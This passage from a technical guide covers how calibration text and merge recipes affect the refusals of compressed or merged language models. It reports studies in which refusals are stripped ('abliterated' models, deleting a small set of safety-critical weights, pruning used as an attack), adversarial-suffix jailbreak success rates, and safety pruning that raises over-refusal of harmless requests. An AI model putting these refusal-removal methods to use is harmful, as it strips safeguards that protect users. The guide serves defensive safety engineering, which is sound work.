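| WikiText | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random question-and-answer examples | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| Best mixture | 85.0% | 10.0 points |

To build the best mixture, the researchers scored 1,024 candidate questions with the full-precision model and ranked them by doubt, defined as 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the model's top two options. They filled 75% of a 128-sample calibration set with the most doubtful questions and the rest with ordinary text and questions. However, most of the improvement over WikiText came from using text in the form of questions and answers, which is easy to do.

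The benefit at 75% doubtful questions looks partly like luck, because it is almost absent at 50% and gone at 100%. Agreement with the original model was 81.0% with no doubtful questions, 81.4% with half, 85.0% with three quarters and 80.8% with only doubtful questions. On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, the model calibrated on the 75% mixture agreed with the original less often than the one calibrated on random samples in the task's format (81.8% against 83.6%). NF4, which uses no calibration text, agreed more often than either, at 86.4%.

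Yang and colleagues give a general reason to expect such trade-offs. If close calls make up a share θ of the cases that matter in use and a share r of the calibration set, the possible mismatch between use and calibration grows with |θ − r|, so no single r can suit every use. They present this as a guide to design, and it does not predict the best ratio for a particular tool.

The choice of text mattered much more here than in the study by Paglieri and colleagues, which found almost no effect on newer models. Both studies used 4-bit GPTQ and included Mistral 7B, so the results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Average accuracy mostly reflects questions on which a model strongly favors one answer, while the choice between answering and declining is often close, so small errors can change it. Refusing a harmful request may be a similar kind of choice. But declining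 because a passage lacks the answer differs from declining because the answer would hurt someone, and the two may depend on different activity inside the model.

### What the safety studies changed

Research on safety and quantization has focused more on the objective, the quantity the tool minimizes, than on the text. Fair-GPTQ is the most useful case because Proskurina and colleagues varied the two separately. Their method takes pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other its opposite, and adds a penalty of α‖Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖² to GPTQ's usual error, where X₀ and X₁ are the inputs from the two sentences. The penalty pushes the quantized layer to produce similar outputs for both sentences. When α is zero, the objective is the same as plain GPTQ's.

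They measured social bias, not refusals. In UnQover, a set of ambiguous questions about people, the right answer is always "unknown". The other two measures give the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely, so 50 is neutral. These are the results for Alibaba's 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 Instruct:

| Method | Calibration text | UnQover accuracy | CrowS-Pairs score | Occupation score |
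|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | None | 73.1% | 60.7 | 43.0 |
| GPTQ | C4 | 71.3% | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| GPTQ | CrowS-Pairs | 72.0% | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| GPTQ | StereoSet | 71.7% | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Fair-GPTQ | CrowS-Pairs | 79.2% | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| Fair-GPTQ | StereoSet | 73.6% | 59.3 | 59.5 |

Under plain GPTQ, replacing web pages with sentences about stereotypes moved the first two measures by less than a point. The occupation score varied by six points, but it is noisy. Its standard deviation was 3.2 across five calibration sets drawn for another model quantized with Fair-GPTQ. The score was also far from the original 43.0 with all three texts, so quantization itself changed it more than the choice of text did.

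Changing the quantization objective had a larger effect than changing the calibration text, especially on Mistral 7B Instruct. With StereoSet as the calibration text, the model's UnQover accuracy rose from 33.3% under GPTQ to 58.9% under Fair-GPTQ. Replacing StereoSet with CrowS-Pairs under plain GPTQ only changed it from 33.3% to 32.0%. The text does matter when the objective uses its content. Under Fair-GPTQ, Qwen gained much more from CrowS-Pairs than from StereoSet, and the researchers found no reduction in bias when they replaced proper pairs with unrelated sentences.

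Wee and colleagues held the text fixed and changed only the objective. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, needs two reference models, the safety-trained chat model and the base model from before that training. It first learns transformations like AWQ's, but more elaborate, while leaving the weights unchanged. The loss pulls the output probabilities towards the chat model's and pushes them away from the base model's. At each point in the text, the push applies only to the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. All of this happens before GPTQ rounds the weights, whereas Q-resafe retrains a model after quantization.

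All the versions they compared used 128 samples from WikiText, with no safety data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SafetyBench score was 62.6 at full precision. With weights and activations at 4 bits, it was 57.2 when the loss was ordinary squared error, 58.0 when the loss matched the chat model's probabilities, and 60.1 with the new loss. So changing the objective can recover about half of what quantization lost, without any refusals in the calibration set. But the gain is somewhat fragile. The setting that controls the push gave 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1.0, and the researchers reported the best of these. On Qwen 2, the new loss beat the nearest competing method by only 0.3 points.

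SafetyBench is also a flawed test, because a model can score well on its multiple-choice safety questions by knowing what is dangerous, whether or not it refuses to help. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an "abliterated" copy, altered to remove its refusals. Human raters judged 90.6% of the original's written answers safe, against 58.7% of the copy's, but both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench. Wee and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts on Qwen 2, and their method did best there too, but the evidence about actual refusals comes only from that one model.

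Tan and colleagues designed Q-realign for models that have lost their refusals through fine-tuning. It changes both the calibration text and the quantization objective. They first train a linear classifier at each layer of the original chat model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. For the harmless prompts, they minimize the usual reconstruction error. For the harmful ones, they instead adjust the scaling and clipping so that the classifiers label them as harmful again.

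After fine-tuning on data of which 10% was harmful, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful responses to 44.2% of a set of malicious prompts. Q-realign at 8 bits reduced this share to 8.7%, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the harmful share fell from 67.1% to 4.0%.

The safety gain depends on the new loss as well as the 150 harmful prompts. Without that loss, GPTQ or AWQ would use the same prompts only to preserve the fine-tuned model's responses to them, and that model often complies. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuned model in the comparison was quantized, which makes it harder to tell how much ordinary quantization would have changed.

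None of these experiments changes only the calibration text and then measures refusals of harmful requests, and Wee and colleagues list the effect of calibration datasets on alignment as future work. A simple experiment would quantize one chat model with web text, with ordinary chats, and with chats that include refusals, using the same tool and number of tokens each time, and then measure refusals and over-refusals. The tool has to stay the same because it can have a large effect. Kharinaev and colleagues found that the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 84.4% to 93.3% across three 4-bit methods.

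Until someone publishes such a comparison, the case for putting refusals in a calibration set depends on the mechanics and the SQuAD result. The case is reasonable because the change takes little effort, but the quantized model still needs to be tested to see whether it works.

### Putting a calibration set together

For a chat model, at least part of the calibration text should be chat. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start and end of each turn. Web pages lack these tokens, so the tool can't use C4 to measure how the model behaves around them. The prompts should be formatted with the model's own chat template and include the system prompt that the finished product will use. Each prompt also needs a reply so that the tool measures the model on refusals as well as harmful requests. The full-precision model can write the replies, since the quantized version is supposed to reproduce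 its behaviour. If the full-precision model complies with a harmful request, that dialogue should be left out of the set.

Calibration text should be in the languages that users speak. Paglieri and colleagues found that its language hardly matters, but they ran their tests in English on models calibrated in other languages. Most people do the reverse, calibrating in English and releasing a model that will also be used in Thai or Arabic. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization particularly harmed performance in languages with non-Latin scripts. It seems prudent to include both refusals and ordinary conversations in every language the product supports.

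No experiment gives a good figure for the share of refusal dialogues in a calibration set. The 75% used in Q-realign is not a guide for GPTQ, because in Q-realign the share also sets the weight of the safety loss. When Tan and colleagues used only harmful prompts, no reconstruction term was left and the model produced incoherent text. The 75% used by Yang and colleagues is a share of doubtful reading questions, and it lowered results on other tests. A cautious engineer could try 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% and compare refusals, over-refusals and performance on ordinary tasks.

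The share should be counted in tokens, because GPTQ adds up its measurements token by token. Thirteen refusal dialogues of 150 tokens each are a tenth of the samples in a 128-sample set but less than 1% of the text. Given the margin result, borderline requests are probably more useful than blatant ones. They should include harmless requests that sound alarming, like the one about killing a frozen process, so that the measurements also cover cases where the model rightly agrees to help.

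The usual calibration set of 128 samples is a sound starting point. Yang and colleagues found that the composition of the set mattered more than a larger number of samples, and Paglieri and colleagues used only 32 sequences in their language experiments. A larger set makes sense when it has to cover many languages or kinds of conversation. Otherwise, it is more useful to draw several sets from the same sources, quantize the model with each, and measure how much the refusal rate varies by chance before comparing recipes. This is practical for small models, since even the more elaborate method of Wee and colleagues took about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one data-centre graphics card.

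## Choosing text for pruning

Calibration text has more influence over which weights pruning deletes than over how quantization rounds them.

### How a tool picks the weights to delete

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values. At 50% sparsity, it removes the smaller half of a layer's weights. It needs no text, but it doesn't take inputs into account, and a small weight on a strong input can contribute more to the output than a large weight on a weak one.

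Wanda's score, |w| · ‖x‖, corrects for this. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values across all tokens in the calibration text.

Suppose Wanda must delete one of a neuron's two weights, 0.30 and 0.20. On web text, the norms of their inputs are 8 and 3, so the scores are 2.4 and 0.6, and Wanda deletes the second weight, as magnitude pruning would. On the same number of tokens from refusal dialogues, the second input is far more active. The norms are then 8 and 14, so the scores are 2.4 and 2.8, and Wanda deletes the first weight.

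A few refusals mixed into the web text would not change this choice. The second weight is kept only if the norm of its input exceeds 12, and because the norm adds up squares, about 72% of the tokens would have to come from refusal dialogues. A weight closer to the cutoff would need a smaller share. If the second weight were 0.28, about 34% would be enough.

SparseGPT, the other widely used method, uses the same table XXᵀ as GPTQ. It scores each weight as w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The score estimates how much error would remain if the weight were deleted and the other weights were adjusted to compensate. If the two inputs in the example were always equal on the calibration text, SparseGPT could delete the second weight and raise the first to 0.50 without changing the output on that text. The calibration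 text therefore affects both which weights SparseGPT deletes and the new values of the remaining weights. As with GPTQ, the correction is wrong on text where the two inputs differ.

### Why deletion gives the text more power than rounding

With allowed values 0.10 apart, as in the earlier quantization example, rounding changes a weight by at most half that gap, or 0.05. Deleting the weight of 0.20 changes it by four times as much, which makes the squared error in the output sixteen times as large. On the refusal dialogues above, the squared error is (0.20 × 14)² = 7.84 for deletion and at most 0.49 for rounding. Deletion also removes the connection's signal entirely, however strong its input becomes, while rounding only distorts it slightly.

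In experiments, nonsense calibration text hurt pruning much more than quantization. Paglieri and colleagues quantized Llama 2 with hardly any loss when they calibrated on random punctuation. Bandari and colleagues used Wanda to prune the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 to 50% sparsity. Its average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 45.4% before pruning to 38.2% with calibration on the Pile, a varied collection of training text, to 27.8% with random letters and digits, and to 22.4% with rows of dots.

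The gaps between sensible texts were much smaller. With Wanda, C4 gave 36.6%, less than two points below the Pile, and with SparseGPT the two were within a point of each other. Judged by average accuracy alone, any sensible text seems adequate.

### Refused requests as calibration text

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) changed only the calibration text and measured refusals, a comparison that is missing for quantization. They used Wanda to zero half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with two calibration sets.

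The first set came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The researchers gave 420 of them to Llama 2 and kept those it refused, along with its refusals. The second was a cleaned version of Alpaca from which a phrase filter had removed anything related to safety. They tested with another 100 AdvBench prompts and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

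| Model | Pruning and calibration text | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling, with chat markers | Altered sampling, without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Unpruned | 16% | 9% | 0.6% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 0% | 26% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, filtered Alpaca | 17% | 24% | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama 2 | Magnitude, no text | 60% | 35% | 1% | 49.6% |
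| Llama 3 | Unpruned | 1% | 1% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, filtered Alpaca | 4% | 13% | 11.2% | 12% |

The choice between the two texts makes little difference on plain requests. Even the unpruned Llama 2 complied with 16 of these, probably because they were sent without the markers of Llama's chat format. The difference is clearest with adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search that break refusals when added to the end of a request. Pruning with Alpaca raised the success rate of this attack by 15 points for Llama 2 and 12 points for Llama 3, while pruning with refusals raised it by 4 and 3 points.

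This pattern fits the earlier argument about margins, because a suffix pushes the model close to complying, where the damage from pruning becomes visible.

The evidence is useful but limited. With 100 prompts, the gaps under the suffix attack amount to 11 and 9 answers, each about twice its standard error if the prompts are treated as independent. The gap is in the same direction for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A bigger concern is that the calibration and test prompts come from the same collection. The refusal set may have protected the model's response to requests worded like AdvBench's, and the benefit might be smaller for requests phrased differently. The detector also looks only for refusal phrases, so the 60% for magnitude pruning may include a lot of broken text.

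The safety test contained only harmful prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal. Pruning with refusals instead of Alpaca slightly lowered the average score on five standard tasks, from 61.2% to 59.5% for Llama 2 and from 61.7% to 61.4% for Llama 3.

Chhabra and Khalili also looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, calculated as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Both changes still had these effects after every kind of compression Chhabra and Khalili tried, so a single direction still controlled refusal.

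Quantization left that direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99 (1 means identical). Pruning shifted it:

| Model | Similarity after calibration on refusals | Similarity after calibration on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.351 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3 | 0.732 | 0.902 |

The researchers think this shift is why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their own comparison of calibration texts suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because the text that produced safer models also left the direction less like the original in both models. Part of the shift may come from the measurement. The procedure picks the layer and token position that give the most effective direction, and calibration on refusals changed which layer it picked in both models, while calibration on Alpaca did not. Whatever the explanation, a high similarity score is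 a poor substitute for testing how the model behaves.

They also tried a repair that needs no training, adding a small multiple of the original refusal direction back into the weights of one layer. This makes some of that layer's zeroed weights nonzero again. For the Llama 2 calibrated on Alpaca, the repair cut the success rate of the suffix attack by a relative 41% and hardly changed accuracy.

### Why ordinary text can miss what refusals need

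Both calibration sets in that experiment follow an earlier study. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusals and, separately, for ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights were important for refusals but not for ordinary instructions, and deleting them removed most of the models' safety while leaving their general ability largely intact.

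The best reason to worry about pruning with ordinary text is that it could remove the weights Wei and colleagues isolated. Their method selects weights that rank comparatively low on ordinary text, and a pruning tool calibrated on ordinary text deletes low-ranking weights. Still, the damage in Chhabra and Khalili's experiment was modest, so either many of these weights survive at 50% sparsity or a model can refuse without some of them. Both studies used old models, and newer safety training may distribute refusal across the weights differently.

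### Pruning to make a model safer

Two studies from 2026 reverse the method and delete weights that support harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model's own answers as pruning data, 32 unsafe and 32 safe, each no longer than 50 tokens. The researchers compute a Wanda score for each weight on both kinds of answer, counting only the answer tokens, and divide the unsafe score by the safe one. The weight's size is part of both scores, so it practically cancels out. The ratio then depends almost entirely on how active the weight's input is in unsafe answers compared with safe ones, so the choice of weights to delete depends on little besides the text.

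They delete weights from one component of the model at a time, recompute the scores, and stop once 3% of all weights are gone. For Mistral 7B, the share of unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and a quality score for ordinary conversation fell from 8.07 to 7.13. The trade-off was better for a 23-billion-weight Mistral model, where unsafe responses fell from 15.8% to 3.83% and over-refusal rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. Deleting the 3% evenly in a single pass reduced the smaller model's quality score to 2.70.

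Removing far fewer weights can be enough. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, replaced the Wanda score with a gradient-based one, which estimates how much less likely the model would be to give a harmful answer if a given weight were zero. They kept any weight that also ranked high on ordinary instructions. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B) greatly reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The pruned models kept most of their general abilities but refused more harmless requests, including some questions about personal finance. Fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely undid the reduction in harmful answers.

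Anyone who borrows data from these studies should check whether their pruning tool removes or preserves the weights that the data activates. Si and colleagues deleted the weights that harmful answers activate. Standard Wanda and SparseGPT try to preserve the weights that the calibration text activates, so a set full of harmful answers would protect the model's ability to write them. Orgad and colleagues used pruning to remove refusals as one of the attacks in their tests.

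### Truthfulness, bias and reasoning

Adding text about a desired quality to the calibration set does not reliably preserve that quality. Fu and colleagues studied lie detection using a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They had GPT-4o expand the questions and answers of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, into passages that read like web text. Their mixed calibration set was half these passages and half C4.

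For Llama 3.1 8B at 50% sparsity, the most reliable probe scored 93.2% before pruning and 85.6% after pruning with Wanda, whether the calibration text was C4 alone or the mixture. Changing how many weights each layer lost helped more, raising accuracy to 87.9% with C4 and 88.7% with the mixture. Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights pruning preserves mainly capture syntax. Their mixture slightly improved the pruned model's answers on TruthfulQA, but this is weak evidence because the calibration passages contained the test's answers.

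The text has a larger effect on bias, but here the pruning method is also designed to reduce it. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) extends the paired sentences of Fair-GPTQ to pruning. It adds a penalty to SparseGPT for changing the difference between a layer's outputs on a stereotyped sentence and on its counterpart. After this method removed a quarter of its weights, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.5% on UnQover, whose ambiguous questions have "unknown" as the right answer. The model scored 35.6% after plain SparseGPT with the same text, and 30.1% unpruned.

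They then pruned Qwen 2.5 7B in a pattern called 2:4, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights so that graphics cards can run the model faster. Here are the UnQover scores with two calibration sets:

| Method | Stereotype sentences only | With 256 ordinary dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 28.5% | 42.5% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 24.9% | 47.3% |

The dialogues had nothing to do with stereotypes, but they made the text more varied. The stereotype sentences contain only about 4,000 distinct tokens, so the original set covered little of what the model does. The dialogues also raised the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test. The new objective helped only once the text was varied enough, and even then the model remained far below its original 73.2%. When SparseGPT could choose freely which half of the weights to delete, the stereotype sentences alone gave 78.4%, so the rigid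 pattern lowered the score by far more than the text could raise it.

For models that reason at length before answering, the best calibration text appears to be their own reasoning. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to delete half the weights of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model. As calibration text, they compared general text, published solutions to mathematics problems, and the model's own solutions to the same problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy was 26.6% with the best general text, 24.4% with the published solutions and 35.1% with the model's own solutions.

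When the researchers cut the thinking out of those solutions and kept only the final answers, the advantage over published solutions disappeared. Correctness mattered less. Wrong solutions gave an average score of 40.6% on three hard tests, compared with 41.3% for correct ones. These results don't measure refusal, but the same logic suggests that if a model reasons about a request before declining it, a calibration set should include that reasoning as well as the final refusal.

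### Removing whole experts and layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the experts in each layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Experts hold 116 billion of its 122 billion weights, according to *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). All the experts must stay in memory, so deleting half of them would shrink the model from about 240 to 125 gigabytes.

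Most methods run the calibration text through the model once and score each expert on what they record:

- Frequency counts the tokens that the router sent to the expert.
- EAN (expert activation norm) adds up the size of the expert's output over those tokens.
- REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) multiplies each output's size by the weight the router gave it, then averages over those tokens.

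Suppose a router sends refusals mostly to one expert that handles little else. If the calibration text is programming text, the frequency rule would probably delete that expert. REAP might keep it, because its average does not penalize rarely used experts, but only if some tokens in the text reach the expert and produce a strong output. Calibrating on programming text cannot show whether real models concentrate refusals this way.

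HOPE, a method from Tseng and colleagues, also records how strongly each pair of experts contributes to the same tokens, and deletes the group whose joint contribution is smallest. It did best when 40% or 50% of the experts were removed, beating REAP by up to 6.1 points on a test of software agents. Tseng and colleagues calibrated it on programming exercises or on transcripts of agents fixing software.

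Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the calibration text in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by keeping the experts that best reproduced each layer's output on the calibration samples (64 by default). Adding samples beyond a small number brought no consistent gain. English text also worked well for seven languages under moderate pruning, but results in languages other than English fell faster when few experts remained.

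Varied text did about as well as text that matched the test:

| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 36.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Private collection covering 26 subjects | 40.5% | 61.1% | 50.8% |

All three pruned models scored higher than the original, which is odd for models that have lost experts, so differences of a point or less deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that a small, varied sample is enough to preserve general capability.

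Neither of these expert-pruning studies measured refusal. Salim and colleagues tested mathematics and knowledge, and Tseng and colleagues tested these as well as instruction following, programming and factual questions. A small sample may work so well because experts overlap and several support each common skill. Fewer experts might support a rarer behaviour, and 64 samples of web text could easily contain no refusals.

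Some tools delete whole layers instead. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small language models, found that this lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in every model family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Further training with safety examples restored the refusal rate in at least one family.

### Putting a pruning set together

The earlier advice about chat formats, languages and borderline requests also applies to pruning. The case for including refusals is stronger, because Chhabra and Khalili measured a benefit. But they compared a set of only refusals with a set that had none, and most engineers will want a mix. The worked example suggests that including only a handful of refusals would protect few weights from pruning.

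One alternative is to run Wanda's scoring twice, once on ordinary conversation and once on refusals, and keep any weight that ranks high on either. Ranking the weights separately, as Wei and colleagues did, prevents the larger set of text from dominating the scores. None of the studies above tested this as a way to compress a model, so it would need a comparison with a plain mixture at the same sparsity.

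A refusal is often only a few sentences long, so each sample should hold several complete dialogues. When Bandari and colleagues put a single mathematics question in each 2,048-token sample and filled the rest with padding, average accuracy after pruning with Wanda was 20.5%. Samples full of questions and answers gave 38.0%. Part of that gap comes from the missing answers, but length also matters with web text. Perplexity was 29.2 with samples of 128 tokens and 8.5 with samples of 2,048, compared with 6.9 before pruning.

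The prompts for testing refusals should come from a different collection than the calibration prompts and should include some attacks. In the Llama 2 experiment, testing with only plain requests would have made the two calibration texts look equally safe.

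## Setting a merge recipe

Someone merging models starts from several sets of weights, whereas someone compressing a model starts from one and tries to stay close to it. The models being merged may respond very differently to the same harmful request. Some merged models refuse almost as reliably as their safest source, while others have been less safe than any of their sources.

### Adding task vectors to a base model

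If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the task vector of a fine-tuned model is

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

and the simplest way to combine several of them, called task arithmetic, is

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each coefficient λ sets how much of one model's change to add. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the base model, 0.46 in the customer service copy and 0.38 in the arithmetic copy. The task vectors then contain +0.06 and −0.02 for that weight. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.42.

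The choice of base model affects the merged model's safety. A safety-trained chat model already refuses harmful requests, but each task vector added to it may weaken that behavior. If the base is the raw pretrained model, safety training is part of a task vector, and that vector's coefficient determines how much of it the merge includes.

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of complete models, with weights that add up to 1. This gives the same result as task arithmetic with those weights as coefficients.

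SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc. It treats their weights as two arrows with an angle Ω between them and computes

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

where t runs from 0 (only model A) to 1 (only model B). The arc avoids the slight shrinkage that comes from averaging arrows that point in different directions. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually point in nearly the same direction, however. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma 3 model, and in every layer the cosine similarity to the original weights stayed above 0.99987, an angle of less than one degree. At such small angles SLERP is practically the same as linear averaging, and the two methods gave almost identical results.

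TIES tries to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, say the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to the base weight.

With TIES, one model with large changes can override two models with small ones. If two models each lower a weight by 0.01 and a third raises it by 0.03, the total is +0.01, so TIES discards both reductions and uses +0.03. A plain average would give about +0.003.

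DARE randomly deletes each change in a task vector with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of 0.002 is deleted nine times out of ten and otherwise becomes 0.02, so its expected value stays the same. This leaves fewer parameters where the models' changes conflict. DARE-TIES then applies the sign rule from TIES to the remaining changes.

### What the coefficients can do to a refusal

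Suppose a model refuses a certain request when one internal quantity is at least 0.5, and complies otherwise. The quantity is 1.0 in the safe model and 0.2 in the specialist. Equal weights give 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the merged model refuses. Weights of 0.3 for the safe model and 0.7 for the specialist give 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so it complies. The safe model needs a weight of at least 0.375 for the merged model to refuse. Someone who lowered that weight from 0.40 to 0.35 to gain a little specialist accuracy would lose the refusal, and the accuracy test would not reveal the loss.

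Real models are not this linear. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with the pretrained models they came from, in order to make them less overconfident. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a test based on implicit hate speech. Here are some of the results for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, with SLERP merges in the last two columns:

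| Weight of the chat model | ToxiGen safety score | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2% | 41.4% |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5% | 44.1% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 19.4% | 42.4% |

At a weight of 0.9, the safety score was 58.2, compared with the 82.1 expected from a straight line between the two original models. Giving the pretrained model a tenth of the weight therefore removed about two thirds of the difference between the two models' scores. Instruction following hardly changed. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at the same setting, slightly below its pretrained model's score. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals, and Gemma's score of exactly 43.2 at four settings suggests that the test had reached a floor, but the drop between 1.0 and 0.9 is too large to dismiss.

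Going by the last column, an engineer who picked the weight by MMLU-Pro would settle near 0.4, where the safety score is no better than the pretrained model's. Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety tests, but they also argue that such merges add no new risk to the world because anyone can already download the pretrained model. That is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but it is less reassuring to a company whose customers expect a safe chat assistant.

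The parts of a model also interact. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training, and found that adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. Including more safety-trained weights in a merge recipe may therefore make the resulting model less cautious.

### Where data enters

Choosing a merge recipe usually requires a validation set, although none of the merging formulas so far contains a dataset and these methods are often called data-free. Someone has to set the coefficients, the share of changes that TIES keeps and the share that DARE drops, usually by trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best on the validation set. That set is therefore part of the recipe. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) list no data for the merges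 they found by grid search, but they kept the versions with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field. If a validation set contains only medical questions, the search can select a merge that no longer refuses harmful requests.

RegMean uses data in the calculation itself. For each layer, it finds the merged weights W_M that best reproduce every source model's outputs on that model's own sample text:

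minimize Σᵢ ‖W_M Xᵢ − Wᵢ Xᵢ‖²

The exact solution, as Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, give it, is

W_M = (Σᵢ Wᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ)⁻¹

RegMean uses the same table as GPTQ and SparseGPT, XXᵀ, to determine how much each source model counts. For a single weight with a single input, and equal amounts of text, the merged weight is an average of the source weights, with each counting in proportion to the mean square of its input. Suppose the weight is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.10 in the specialist. If the mean squares are 1 for the safe model's text and 4 for the specialist's, the merged weight is (0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × 4) / 5 = 0.18. If refusal dialogues in the safe model's sample text raise its mean square to 9, the merged weight becomes (0.50 × 9 + 0.10 × 4) / 13 = 0.38, even though the source models are unchanged.

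Buzzega and colleagues found a flaw in this approach. RegMean records the inputs to each layer in the unmerged models, but in the merged model each layer receives the outputs of merged layers. This mismatch was larger in deeper layers of the image models they examined. Their method, Chain of Merges, merges one layer at a time and measures the inputs again before merging the next. They tested it on classifying images and on judging how two sentences relate, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

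A third group of methods fits the coefficients directly to data. AdaMerging, described earlier, adjusts them to make the merged model more confident. *Expert Merging* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts them so that the merged model imitates the specialist models. The merged model is trained to match the mathematics specialist's internal activity and output probabilities on mathematics prompts, and the programming specialist's on programming prompts. Training changes only the coefficients, one per layer for each specialist, and a penalty keeps them near their starting values. The prompts need no answers, because the specialists supply the targets.

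Setting a merge recipe takes very little data. When Zhang and colleagues merged three specialists based on Mistral 7B, the average score on five tests was 47.2% with three prompts per task, 47.4% with five, 46.4% with ten and 46.8% with 100. Two models that also process images did best with five and ten prompts. The penalty probably explains part of why so few prompts are enough. Without it, the Mistral average fell to 40.8%, so much of the result depends on good starting values, which the researchers took from task arithmetic merges they had already validated.

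They drew the prompts from the tasks' training or test sets and measured only ability. One of their Mistral specialists was MAmmoTH2, a mathematics and science model. A year earlier, Hammoud and colleagues had found that more than a third of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. The fitting step used five prompts per task and no task involved refusing, so it would not penalise a merge that inherited this behaviour.

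### One unsafe source model

The debate about merging and safety largely goes back to Hammoud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to measure the safety of merged language models. They merged safety-trained chat models with less safe specialist models, gave the merged models 1,733 harmful prompts, and used Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier to label each answer as safe or unsafe.

They set the recipes in several ways, including a grid search for the highest accuracy in the specialist's field and an evolutionary search. An evolutionary search tries a batch of recipes, scores them, and draws the next batch from settings close to the best. Here, each recipe's score was based on how likely the merged model was to give the answers in a small synthetic dataset.

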